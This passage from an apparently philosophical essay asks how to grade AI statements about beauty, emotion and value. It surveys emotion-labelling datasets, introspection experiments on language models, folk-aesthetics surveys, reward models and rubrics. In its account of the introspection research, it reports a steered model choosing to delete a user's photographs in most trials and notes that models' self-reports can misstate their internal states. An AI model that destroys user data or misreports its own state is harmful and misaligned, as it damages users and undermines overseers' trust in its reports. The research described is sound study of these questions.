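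A monist also has some reason to separate the marks, because a system that is good at dates may be bad at judging paintings even if truth is the same in both. But pluralism creates a further problem if some questions have no stable verdict. Suppose the original paragraph, with its one mistake about the wood, is right that the painting is beautiful and better than the copy, but nobody can settle whether the museum ought to lend it more often. The score is 5 out of 6, or 83%, if the grader leaves out the unsettled statement, and 5 out of 7, or 71%, if the grader counts it as a failure.

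Kölbel's distinction suggests reporting two scores. With the unsettled statement left out, the paragraph would score 5 out of 6 for deflationary truth. If only the factual statements are objective, it would score 3 out of 4 for substantial truth.

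## Statements about emotion

"The painting is anguished" has stayed out of most of the scores so far because it may not be an evaluation. It is one of four kinds of statement that use emotion words and that people often run together:

- "I am sad" reports the speaker's own feeling.
- "Van Gogh was in distress" ascribes a feeling to someone else.
- "The painting is anguished" ascribes an expressive quality to a thing that has no feelings.
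- "Your anger is justified" claims that a feeling is fitting, i.e. that its object merits it.

Reports and ascriptions of feeling, at least, can be graded as true or false, even if emotions are subjective.

### Feelings are facts that are hard to check

The correspondence theory applies to statements about emotion because there are facts about minds. Suppose that Ann is sad. Then her "I am sad" and Ben's "Ann is sad" are both true, and the same state of Ann's makes them true. If Priya thinks that Ann is only tired, Priya is mistaken. "Sad" has borderline cases, as do words for physical traits, such as "tall".

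What Ann says about her feelings is usually better evidence than anything Ben has, but it isn't conclusive. She can lie, and someone who slams a door while insisting "I'm not angry" may be sincere but wrong.

Ben has to go by what Ann says and does, and many people think he can also read her face. Technology companies have sold software on that assumption. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that about 25% of angry people scowl, and that people also scowl when they are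 concentrating or have a stomach ache.

Suppose a grader relies on scowls to judge whether statements that someone is angry are true. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 are angry, and 5 of those scowl. If 10% of the other 80 also scowl, that adds 8 people. Only 5 of the 13 scowling people (38%) are then angry, and the grader would also miss 15 of the 20 angry people.

Facial expressions are better evidence about groups than about individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* studied reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, and could use the average expression a video produced to predict the average feeling "with remarkable accuracy". Average expressions might therefore help show how an audience felt, but individuals still varied a lot, so the method is much less useful for finding out whether Ann is angry.

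### What the labels are labels of

AI developers also need reference answers for emotion in text. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 raters label about 58,000 Reddit comments using 27 emotion categories and "neutral". The raters had to identify the emotions "expressed by the writer", but were not shown the writer's name or the forum the comment came from.

Each comment had three raters, or five if the first three had no label in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, and at least three agreed for 31%. Agreement varied by emotion. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.749 for gratitude and 0.095 for grief.

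Later audits criticised the GoEmotions labels. The Next Web (2022) reported that workers at Surge AI had judged 308 of 1,000 random comments to be badly mislabelled, though Surge AI sells data labelling and so had an interest in the result. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), human evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to the original human ones 66.4% of the time. These are good reasons to doubt the labels, but both audits compared one set of observers with another, and neither involved asking the people who had written the comments.

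Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, did ask the writers. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts using the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post, three who shared the writer's age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these. Five AI models from 2023 and 2024 labelled the posts too. The results, averaged over the emotions and with the writers' labels as the reference answers, were:

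| Observers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| AI models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

F1 combines precision and recall using the same formula as *VERISCORE*. The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that writers had marked. When they applied a label, they were right about as often as the people were, but neither was right often. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar gap in customer-service conversations. Agreement between participants' own labels and observers' labels averaged about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In some cases, participants reported feeling neutral while observers saw desire.

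So it is a mistake to treat observers' agreement as the fact about what a person felt. If someone miserable writes a cheerful post to keep up appearances, and all six observers label it "joy", their agreement is very good evidence for the true statement "Readers find this post joyful", but "The writer was happy" is false however many observers agree. High agreement can make the mistake harder to notice. Li and colleagues found that the AI models generally agreed with each other more than the human observers did, although the models' labels often failed to match the writers'.

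The writers' labels can also differ from what they felt when they posted. Li and colleagues asked them, up to a year later, which emotions they believed a post expressed. This is still closer to the right question, which is what they felt at the time.

Datasets can use the same emotion label differently. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one AI model on three emotion datasets, with a separate output for each, and ran it on the same 2,765 texts. The output trained on a dataset called BRIGHTER classified 70.8% of the texts as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions classified 7.6% that way. The two outputs ranked the texts in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.897), so they differed mostly in how much fear a text needed to get the label. Much of that difference reflects how common the label was in each training set, so adjusting the threshold could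 fix a lot of it. For surprise, though, the outputs for two of the datasets ranked the texts quite differently (a correlation of 0.329), and adjusting the threshold cannot fix that. A grader who marks "This comment is fearful" against one dataset is partly grading whether the AI system uses the word as that dataset does.

### What makes a painting anguished

Even perfect evidence about van Gogh's feelings wouldn't settle whether *The Starry Night* is anguished, since artists have made joyful works while depressed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* distinguishes expressing an emotion, which requires someone to feel it, from being *expressive of* one. A Saint Bernard's drooping face is expressive of sadness even if the dog is happy. Philosophers' theories of how this is possible are mainly about music, but they can be adapted to painting.

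*Art, Expression in* states the arousal theory for artworks in general, saying that a work expresses a feeling if it can arouse that feeling in its audience. A grader could then test a statement about a painting's emotion by surveying museum visitors. But a visitor can see that a painting is anguished and feel nothing, or feel delighted by it. Derek Matravers replies that the work need only arouse a reaction, such as pity, that would be appropriate to a person expressing the emotion. But it is unclear why someone who feels no pity for a painting would be reacting inappropriately.

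Stephen Davies and Peter Kivy instead explain expressiveness by resemblance. Sad music moves slowly and downwards, as sad people do, and perhaps van Gogh's churning brushstrokes resemble the movements of someone in anguish. On this account, a painting can express anguish even if a visitor is unmoved by it. However, the brushstrokes also resemble water, and it is hard to say which resemblances count without asking what viewers see in the painting.

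Jerrold Levinson thinks we hear expressive music as coming from an imagined person, or persona. Critics object that a piece of music rarely determines one story about this person. *The Starry Night* doesn't determine one story either, since one viewer might imagine somebody in torment and another somebody in awe.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such descriptions are literal. Davies thinks "sad" has a second, related meaning, which we use when we call a tragic mask sad, so "The music is sad" can be literally true. Roger Scruton thinks the sentence is a metaphor that we can't paraphrase. If Scruton is right, a grader who considers only literal content would have to mark "The painting is anguished" false, along with much good criticism, so it would be better to leave such metaphors ungraded.

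Davies's view seems more natural for a simple word like "anguished". If we accept it, the statement can correspond to a fact about how the painting looks, or about how people see it, without the canvas feeling anything. The statement also isn't an evaluation, since an anguished painting can be good or bad. The sensible test is to ask people who have looked carefully which emotion the painting expresses, not which one they feel. Agreement among observers is much stronger evidence here than it was for what Reddit commenters felt, because how people see the painting is at least close to what the statement is about.

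### Whether anger is justified

"Your anger is justified" can mean that the anger is useful, that it is morally acceptable, or that it is fitting. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have argued that fittingness should be kept separate from the other two. Olson (2023), in a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, gives the example of a racist joke, which can merit amusement even if there are moral reasons not to be amused. In another case, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Guilt isn't fitting, because he did nothing wrong, but we admire him for feeling it.

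An emotion can also be fitting in kind but not in degree. IAI's *Anger is not a guide to truth or morality* uses D'Arms and Jacobson's terms, "shape" for the kind of emotion and "size" for its degree. Your anger at a driver who recklessly cuts you off may have the right shape, but it has the wrong size if you try to run the other car off the road.

If a user tells an AI system that Ben cut her off, and it replies "Your anger is justified", a grader has to check whether Ben did cut her off, which is an ordinary question of fact. If he wasn't driving that day, her anger at him isn't fitting. But if he did cut her off, the grader still has to decide whether it was an offence and how much anger it merited, which are evaluative questions.

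D'Arms and Jacobson try to give the evaluation a scientific basis. Yao (2024) explains in *Priorities* that they use psychological evidence about what triggers anger and what it makes people do to argue that to be angry is to appraise something as an offence. They leave it to ethics to determine what counts as one. Yao objects that we already take an ethical stance when we choose "offence" over other candidates, such as "wrongdoing" or "being obstructed by another person". Olson objects that the nature of fittingness remains obscure. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger partly on the ground that it reflects deep human concerns, but hostility to strangers may reflect such concerns too. They accept that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, and Olson asks why it couldn't also undermine anger.

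These objections seem strong for anger, but fear may be an easier case. Berker (2025) challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that we can't say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning people's responses (*What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*). If fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, for instance, accident statistics are good evidence about whether a fear of flying is fitting. How much fear a given danger merits is still an evaluative question, and all the positions on beauty and value apply to it too.

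### When an AI system reports a feeling

"I feel calm" can be true or false even when an AI system writes it. Read in the ordinary way, it is true if the system feels calm and false if it doesn't. But nobody knows what in a language model, if anything, would count as feeling calm, so the statement's truthmaker is uncertain.

If calm has to be felt, a system can be calm only if it has experiences. Functionalists identify an emotion by what it does, such as how it affects behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that emotion concepts correspond to patterns of activity inside a model and that strengthening these patterns changes its output. On a functionalist account, these patterns are emotion-like states, but it remains uncertain whether anything feels them. The survey also gives two reasons to discount what models write about their feelings. Their training data is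 full of people describing feelings, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it.

An AI model's statement "I feel calm" is harder to dismiss than Gemini's claim about eating pizza. A grader who reads it as a claim about felt calm should leave it ungraded, since grading it false would assume an answer to the open question of whether AI models feel anything.

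Researchers can test a more limited claim, that a model's report tracks an internal state. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if a suitable causal connection links the internal state to the report's content. Being true isn't enough, because a system trained to write "I feel calm" in every conversation would sometimes be right by luck.

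Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such a connection by adding a known pattern to a model's activity. To get a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the model's activity on a text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. With this pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before the pattern had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words. At the best setting, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) judged only the first token (a word or part of a word) of a model's answer, and also found evidence that altered internal states cause the reports.

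These results show that some reports depend on internal states, but they mostly concern concepts. The evidence on feelings is less encouraging. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small open models hold 100 conversations each. After each reply, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with simple measures of the model's internal activity, called probes, for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

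Where ratings and probe scores were reliably linked, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when researchers read it before asking the question, and 13.6% when they read it afterwards. Asking the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as much. Artificially shifting the internal state usually changed the rating in the expected direction, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But a rating was linked more closely to its own probe than to the probes for the other feelings in only 9 of 32 cases. When a grader asks a model whether it is calm, the answer may therefore be about the state that the question produced, and it may not be about calm at all.

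While open models worked on neutral tasks, Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a pattern that earlier researchers had identified with pain, and then asked the models what had changed. For comparison, Ferrara ran trials with no added pattern, with random patterns that disrupted the output equally, and with only the text the model had written under the pattern. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active during the question, at about the strength used in the earlier research, raised the rate to no more than 1.9% in any model.

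The models had a state to report. A probe distinguished the pain pattern from a sadness pattern with 98–100% accuracy, and after some extra training the smaller models could report the pain pattern on every new task. The pattern also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16–29% under the sadness pattern.

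"Nothing has changed" can be false when a model writes it, and a grader with access to the model's internal activity can show that. It is harder to show that "I am in pain" would have been true. When Ferrara had a model complete sentences beginning "I feel" while the pain pattern was active, it often used words like "guilty" and "ashamed", but never words for physical pain. The probe detects the pattern almost perfectly, but "pain" may not be the right name for it.

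## Whether people agree about beauty and think others mistaken

Several arguments about beauty rely on claims that researchers can test. Realists say that ordinary people treat a dispute about beauty as having a right answer. Mackie's error theory depends on much the same claim, since people can't be in error about objective beauty unless they believe in it. Hume's theory requires qualified critics to agree often enough to have a joint verdict. Testing these claims means finding out whether people think that someone who disagrees with them about beauty is mistaken, and whether informed judges converge.

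### Asking people who is right

In *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* (2012), Cova and Pain asked 30 people in Paris, mostly students, to judge 15 short disputes between two friends, Agathe and Ulrich. In one, the friends hear a nightingale, and Agathe calls its singing beautiful while Ulrich says it definitely isn't. Nine disputes were about the beauty of artworks, natural things or people. Three were factual, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and three were about matters like whether pasta with ketchup is good. Participants could answer that one friend was right and the other wasn't, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to speak of correctness.

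When two friends disagreed about beauty, people seldom said that one was right. Answers about beauty and ketchup did not differ statistically significantly, but both differed greatly from answers about factual disputes. Another 30 people gave the same pattern of answers about ugliness. Then 20 people thought of a work they themselves found beautiful and imagined someone disagreeing. Only two said that one side was right and the other wrong.

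These samples were tiny, so *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) repeated the last test with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Only 7% said one side was correct and the other wasn't, while 41% said both were correct and 52% said neither was. The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. The regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said both were correct, and in South America 69% said neither was.

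The wording is a problem because the imagined opponent "does not find this thing beautiful", and two people can both be right about what they find beautiful. Cova and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 214 Americans. Half imagined saying "I think that this tower is round" and hearing someone disagree, and the other half imagined saying that they found a painting very beautiful. About 70% said that only one side was correct about the tower, against 13% for the painting. Among another 103 people who considered the plainer claim "This painting is beautiful", the figure was 23%. So the wording matters, but it explains only a small part of the gap. The question is also rather imprecise, since about 30% wouldn't say that only one side was correct even about the tower.

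### Giving people more to choose from

Nick Zangwill objected that "right" can mean "justified". If you guess that it is raining and it is, you have said something true, but we might not say you were right. Perhaps people think there is a truth about the nightingale's song but that neither friend has good grounds for a view.

Cova, in *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics*, grants that this happens with some questions. In one earlier study, only about half of the participants thought that somebody had to be mistaken in a dispute about whether Confucius ate soup on his 21st birthday, which is a factual question that nobody can answer. Cova therefore gave people six disputes and a longer list of answers. The results for five of them, rounded, were:

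| Dispute | One is right | There is an answer, but neither can know it | Both are right, since it depends on the person or situation | Each has part of the truth | There is no fact of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is smaller than Jupiter | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday | 15% | 46% | 3% | 6% | 31% |
| It is hard to run two miles without a break | 5% | 2% | 70% | 10% | 13% |
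| This hamburger is tasty | 2% | 1% | 62% | 8% | 26% |
| The *Mona Lisa* is beautiful | 3% | 3% | 41% | 11% | 40% |

Zangwill was right about Caesar's soup, but hardly anyone gave that answer about the *Mona Lisa*. People who thought there was no single right answer split evenly between "it depends" and "no fact of the matter", which is roughly how contextualists differ from Ayer.

Answers to other questions are more encouraging for realists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024), when Cova asked who had said something *true*, 40% answered that only one side had, and 39% that both had. For a dispute about whether a thing was made of steel, 71% said that only one side had. Zangwill had also suggested asking whether one judgement was *better* than the other. About 38% said so for "beautiful", but 45% said so for "agreeable",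 which Zangwill expected people to treat as only a matter of liking. Cova concludes that people who call one judgement better may only be siding with it. That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about the 40% too.

Andow (2021), in *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, objects instead that if people must pick one answer, anyone who feels that beauty is somehow unlike a matter of fact has to reject the only answer a realist would accept. Andow went back to data on a dispute over whether van Gogh's sunflower paintings are beautiful, in which some participants had rated each answer separately. Of these participants, 30% agreed that the paintings are beautiful and so the person who denied it was wrong, 20% agreed that they are not beautiful and so the person who said they were was wrong, and 46% agreed that one of the two was wrong but they didn't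 know which. Altogether, 48% accepted at least one of these statements.

Studies of colour give Andow's view some support. In one, 47% of people chose "no fact of the matter" about whether a tomato is red. In another, people could first say that things look different to different observers and that we use colour words differently. After that, 72% agreed that there is an absolute fact about an object's colour.

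Between 7% and 48% of people think that a dispute about beauty has a right answer, depending on how they are asked. I would not put much weight on any single figure, but even the highest is well below what one would expect if common sense were firmly realist.

### Moral claims, and easy comparisons

Realists tend to be most confident about lopsided comparisons, such as Bach's fugues against Budd's random notes. In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people whether some statements of this kind were true, false or just an opinion or attitude. Cova and Pain report that 84% chose "opinion" for "Shakespeare was a better writer than is Dan Brown", and 96% did for a comparison of Miles Davis with Britney Spears. Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues later told people which of two works critics had historically acclaimed, or had them compare a work they liked a lot with one they liked much less.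 Neither made people more willing to call the comparison a matter of fact.

People can call Shakespeare's superiority an opinion without doubting it. Goodwin and Darley's participants called such statements opinions even when they strongly agreed with them. The answer options are also awkward, because someone can think that a statement is both an opinion and true. But the result shows that even if nearly everyone agreed with "It is better than a beginner's copy", we wouldn't know whether they thought there was a right answer.

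Goodwin and Darley's participants called aesthetic statements opinions more often than moral ones. James Beebe and colleagues found the same pattern in China, Poland and Ecuador, where people were less inclined to say that somebody must be mistaken about taste than about morality, though the questions about taste included food. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found, however, that people gave more relativist answers about a moral dispute when the two sides came from more distant cultures.

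Readers who hear "The museum ought to lend it more often" as a moral claim may expect it to have a right answer, even if they don't expect one for "It is beautiful". This is some reason to doubt that one account must cover all evaluative statements, although people could be wrong to treat the two claims differently.

### What people tick and what they do

Zangwill's main objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a survey answer doesn't reveal what a person's practice commits them to. Beginners in ethics classes, for example, say that all moral views are equally correct, but also that it is very bad to think otherwise. People who take part in a social ritual may likewise be unable to describe it. Evers adds that many of the studies contrast taste with scientific fact, which may prompt people to voice a theory about taste that they don't follow when they argue about a painting.

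Evers's point is fair for Cova and Pain's first two experiments, which mixed questions about nightingales with questions about Proust. But it doesn't explain the result of the follow-up about the tower, in which each person saw only one of the two disputes and the figure for the painting was still 13%.

Zangwill's objection is harder to answer, because a questionnaire can measure only what people are prepared to say. But it leaves realists needing evidence from practice, and the evidence so far isn't much help to them:

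- People argue about beauty. But in a study by Dylan Murray, most were happy to say that they disagreed with someone about whether a thing was beautiful without calling that person incorrect.
- Most people distinguish good taste from bad. They also do so for food and wine.
- Some people feel bad about enjoying certain works. Kris Goffin and Cova traced this to worries about what the enjoyment says about them, and not to the works' lack of merit.

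Cova and Pain also describe how an argument can be worthwhile even if it has no right answer. Friends who miss a pun may find it funny once somebody explains it, and a critic can similarly help people appreciate a painting.

People do think judgements of beauty can go wrong in some ways. If a speaker judged the Eiffel Tower beautiful while on drugs, people were less likely to call the judgement true. A follower of Hume would expect this, and so would an expressivist who thinks we can be mistaken about what caused our feelings.

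Filippo Contesi and colleagues defend realists by arguing that realists only ever claimed people are *implicitly* committed to right answers. Pietroiusti, in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism*, replies that the passages they quote don't show this. Someone who behaves as if there is a right answer may do so because they consciously believe there is one, and Zangwill himself wrote that when we judge confidently, we think the opposite judgement would be incorrect. Pietroiusti seems to have the better reading of Zangwill. Either way, a realist who appeals to an implicit commitment has to explain why so many people deny having it.

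Some of the confusion may come from the word "beautiful", which Doran argues in *True Beauty* has two senses, one to do with pleasing appearances and another to do with deeply held values, such as moral goodness. In the first of two preregistered studies, 243 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how natural phrases sounded. "That is true beauty" averaged 6.23, while "That is true prettiness" averaged 2.67. In the second, 246 people rated sentences describing a woman as beautiful in one sense but not in another. These averaged 4.70, compared with 3.83 when "pretty" replaced "beautiful".

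If "beautiful" has two senses, then when Ann and Ben disagree about whether a thing is beautiful, Ann may be talking about how it looks and Ben about what it stands for. Even a realist could then say that both are correct. Doran didn't ask whether disputes about beauty have right answers.

### What the answers count against

These findings weaken the argument that realism should be the default view because it fits common sense. They don't refute realism itself, since most people could be wrong about beauty. They are also a problem for error theory, since most people who call a painting beautiful don't seem to be claiming that it has objective value. Kant's claim that we demand everyone's agreement looks doubtful too, at least as a description of what people say.

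Truth relativism explains the 7% figure no better than realism does. Under MacFarlane's rule, people who have just named something they find beautiful should count their own judgement as true and the opposite one as false, so they should give the same answer as a realist. A relativist could reply that people took "correct" to mean "not at fault", and Murray's result does look like faultless disagreement. But contextualism accounts for the answer "Both are correct" more simply than relativism does. The answer "It makes no sense to talk about correctness" fits Ayer's view, but the popularity of each answer varies so much between regions that neither contextualism nor Ayer's view counts as common sense.

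Philosophers are more sympathetic to realism. In the PhilPapers survey that Cova and colleagues cite, 41% said that aesthetic value is objective, 34.5% said that it is subjective, and the rest chose "other". Specialists in aesthetics were less likely than other respondents to say "subjective". Studying philosophy may not be the reason. In the 19-country study, people who had chosen philosophy as their subject were more likely to say that only one side was correct (17% did), but taking more philosophy courses made no detectable difference.

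Cova and colleagues suspect that aestheticians mistake their own attitudes for everyone's. Evers suggests that people who know more about art may be better at telling a preference from a good reason. Both could be true, and we can't tell from a survey of opinions whether the specialists are experts about beauty or just a self-selected group.

### Measuring agreement

To find out whether judges converge, researchers can divide their ratings into shared and individual taste. Suppose that Ann and Ben rate three paintings out of ten:

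| Painting | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Ann and Ben both give an average rating of 5, so neither is more generous overall. The squared distances of the six ratings from 5 add up to 28. If each rating were replaced by its painting's average, the total would be 16. The remaining 12 comes from Ann's and Ben's departures from those averages. In this small sample, shared taste accounts for 16 ÷ 28, or 57%, of the variation, and individual differences for 43%.

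If we add a crude painting that both of them rate 1, the same calculation gives 40 ÷ 52, or 77%, although neither has changed their mind. A high figure may therefore mean only that the set included some very bad pictures. The figure for individual differences also includes the effect of careless ratings. Researchers have to show people the same painting twice, without telling them, to see whether a rating such as Ben's 5 for painting C reflects his taste or a slip.

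Agreement among ordinary raters is also not the same as agreement among informed ones. For instance, the people who rated photographs for Abe and colleagues weren't qualified critics in Hume's sense, so Hume would have expected them to differ.

### Whether familiarity explains the canon

Hume's best evidence that people come to agree about beauty was the test of time, but James Cutting's experiments cast doubt on that evidence. Cutting found that merely showing people impressionist paintings made them like the paintings more, so we may admire famous works because we keep seeing them.

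Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested whether seeing a painting repeatedly makes people like it more. They used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, which they and many critics consider bad, and paintings by John Everett Millais, which they and many critics consider good. The more often people saw the Kinkades, the less they liked them. Liking for the Millais paintings seemed to rise, but not by a statistically significant amount. So repeated exposure doesn't always make people like a painting more, and the test of time may help separate good art from bad.

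The study is weaker evidence that the Millais paintings really are better. It compared only two painters, and the researchers relied on critical opinion to decide which was good. Kinkade's pictures may just become tiresome more quickly. On a response-dependent view, that might be part of what makes them worse, whereas a realist would say people were gradually noticing how bad they are.

Bence Nanay doubts that exposure matters much to realism. The experiments measure quick reactions, while a considered judgement of a painting takes time. They also show that seeing a painting changes how much people like that painting, but not how much they like others in the same style. These are good reasons not to treat Cutting's result as a refutation of Hume, but they also limit how much Meskin's result supports Hume.

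### Why agreement wouldn't settle it

Suppose that researchers assembled a large group of careful, experienced judges and tested them properly. The main positions would interpret the results like this:

| Position | If the judges agree | If they still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | They may all be detecting beauty | At least one side has misjudged it |
| Error theory | They share a mistake, perhaps because they share a psychology | Mackie's argument from disagreement gets stronger |
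| Expressivism | They share an attitude | They have opposed attitudes |
| Response-dependence, with critics as judges | Their joint verdict settles whether the thing is beautiful | There is no joint verdict |
| Truth relativism | The statement has the same truth value by all their standards | It is true by some of their standards and false by others |
| Wright's pluralism | Their verdict may be superassertible | There may be no stable verdict |

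Agreement can't prove realism, because people with similar brains and similar training would often agree even if there were nothing to detect. Almost everyone dislikes the smell of rotting meat, but few people infer that its nastiness is independent of how people respond to it. Agreement can't prove response-dependence either, since conservators agree that a painting is on canvas, and that fact doesn't depend on their responses. The two views differ over whether a unanimous and fully informed panel could still be wrong, and evidence of agreement can't settle that question.

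Persistent disagreement might be more informative. If two judges held steady but opposite verdicts, and researchers could find no fault in how either had reached them, that would be evidence that beauty lacks Cognitive Command. A realist could still say that one judge's pleasure was misleading, but without independent evidence of which judge was misled, only a prior belief in realism would support that claim.

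## How evaluative AI answers are graded, and what each method assumes

Developers train and test AI systems on poems, designs and research plans even though philosophers disagree about value. They can count people's preferences, ask experts, record how raters differ, or have the system report other people's opinions instead of giving its own.

To compare these methods, suppose an AI system writes "It is beautiful" about a short poem, and ten people then read the poem. Seven call it beautiful and three say it isn't. Three of the ten teach poetry, and only one of the teachers calls it beautiful.

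### Counting preferences

The simplest method is a majority vote. If seven people call a poem beautiful and three disagree, the poem is labelled "beautiful" and the system's statement that it is beautiful is graded as correct. The label would be the same if the vote had been ten to nil or six to four.

In practice, developers more often ask people which of two texts they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices. A reward model gives each text a number. In the common Bradley–Terry version, if texts A and B have scores a and b, then:

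probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If 70% of raters prefer poem A to poem B, the poems' scores should end up about 0.85 apart. The gap would be wider if more raters preferred A, so it partly reflects the size of the minority. But a system that learns to write whatever scores highest will write poems like A for everyone, including the 30% who prefer B.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit and tested them on another 2,480. The best models picked the story people had preferred in 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training. Fein and colleagues say that open-ended stories have no ground truth, so these figures measure agreement with readers.

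Agreement was much lower on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts that *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced. The set excludes texts with bad grammar or factual mistakes, and the texts in each pair are matched for length, so they should differ only in things like originality and style. Ordinary reward models agreed with the human labels 52.7% of the time and general-purpose AI judges 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models have mostly learned to spot errors. That is plausible, and may also partly explain why the *LitBench* scores are higher.

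The paper's most striking figure, 81.8% accuracy for reward models that write out their reasoning, is only one model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the average for all three such models across both languages is about 65%. Some single-genre scores also look unreliable. One reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%, but nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category contained very few pairs.

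In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as judges on 526 of the pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed with the labels 53% of the time, GLM-5.1 59%, and Qwen3-32B 64% when it reasoned first. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may be out of date.

Chen and colleagues also had judges decide whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the correct final answer. Giving the judges reference material raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 71% to 82% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 60% to 89%. Chen and colleagues report no such test for creative writing, and it is hard to see what the reference material would be other than another person's opinion of the two texts.

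Majority voting fits the response-dependent view that beauty consists in how most people respond. On that view, a vote is evidence of beauty if the voters are representative. Ten voters are too few to show much. If exactly half of all readers would call the poem beautiful, at least seven out of ten randomly chosen readers would still do so about 17% of the time.

The labels that WritingPreferenceBench calls preferences are closer to the judgments of a panel of critics than to a public vote. They come from 11 annotators who passed a writing test and then had eight hours of training with a scoring guide. A pair of texts was included only if at least two out of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores were at least a point apart.

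### Asking experts, and writing down what they look for

If we use an expert panel instead, only the three poetry teachers' votes count. Two of them don't think our poem is beautiful, so the label is "not beautiful" and the system's statement is graded as wrong.

A rubric is a list of things to look for, with a weight for each. It lets a grader, often another AI model, apply the experts' criteria without the experts. If w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 when the text meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a common way to get the score is:

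score = sum of (w × c) ÷ sum of w

A poetry rubric might give 3 points for fresh imagery, 2 for avoiding clichés and 1 for controlled rhythm. A poem with fresh imagery, controlled rhythm and a few clichés scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. If we swap the weights for imagery and clichés, the same poem scores 3 out of 6, or 50%.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses scores of this kind to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. The paper describes grading against a known correct answer as a special case. If the rubric's only criterion is "matches the correct answer", with a weight of 1, the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

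The mathematics is right, but it could obscure how a rubric for poetry differs from an answer key. A conservator can show that an answer key is wrong about canvas by examining the painting, but no comparable check would show that imagery deserves 3 points instead of 2. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no verifiable signal. Developers can train on the resulting scores, but the scores are only as good as the choice of criteria. If Sibley was right about aesthetic terms, a rubric for beauty will need words like "fresh", which take taste to apply.

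*DesignTaste* (2026), which tests designs that AI models make, sensibly reports five separate scores, so that readers can interpret them as scores for the qualities the judge was told to assess. A design can then do well on a named quality without anyone having to call it good overall.

Expert comparisons can give away the answer through details unrelated to quality. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired better and worse works, such as brand designs and books, using the verdicts of at least three experts per item. The side on which the better work appeared was strongly skewed, with a figure of 0.916 before they randomised the sides and about 0.5 afterwards. Before that change, a judge could do well by always picking the same side. They also had to remove clues from the file names.

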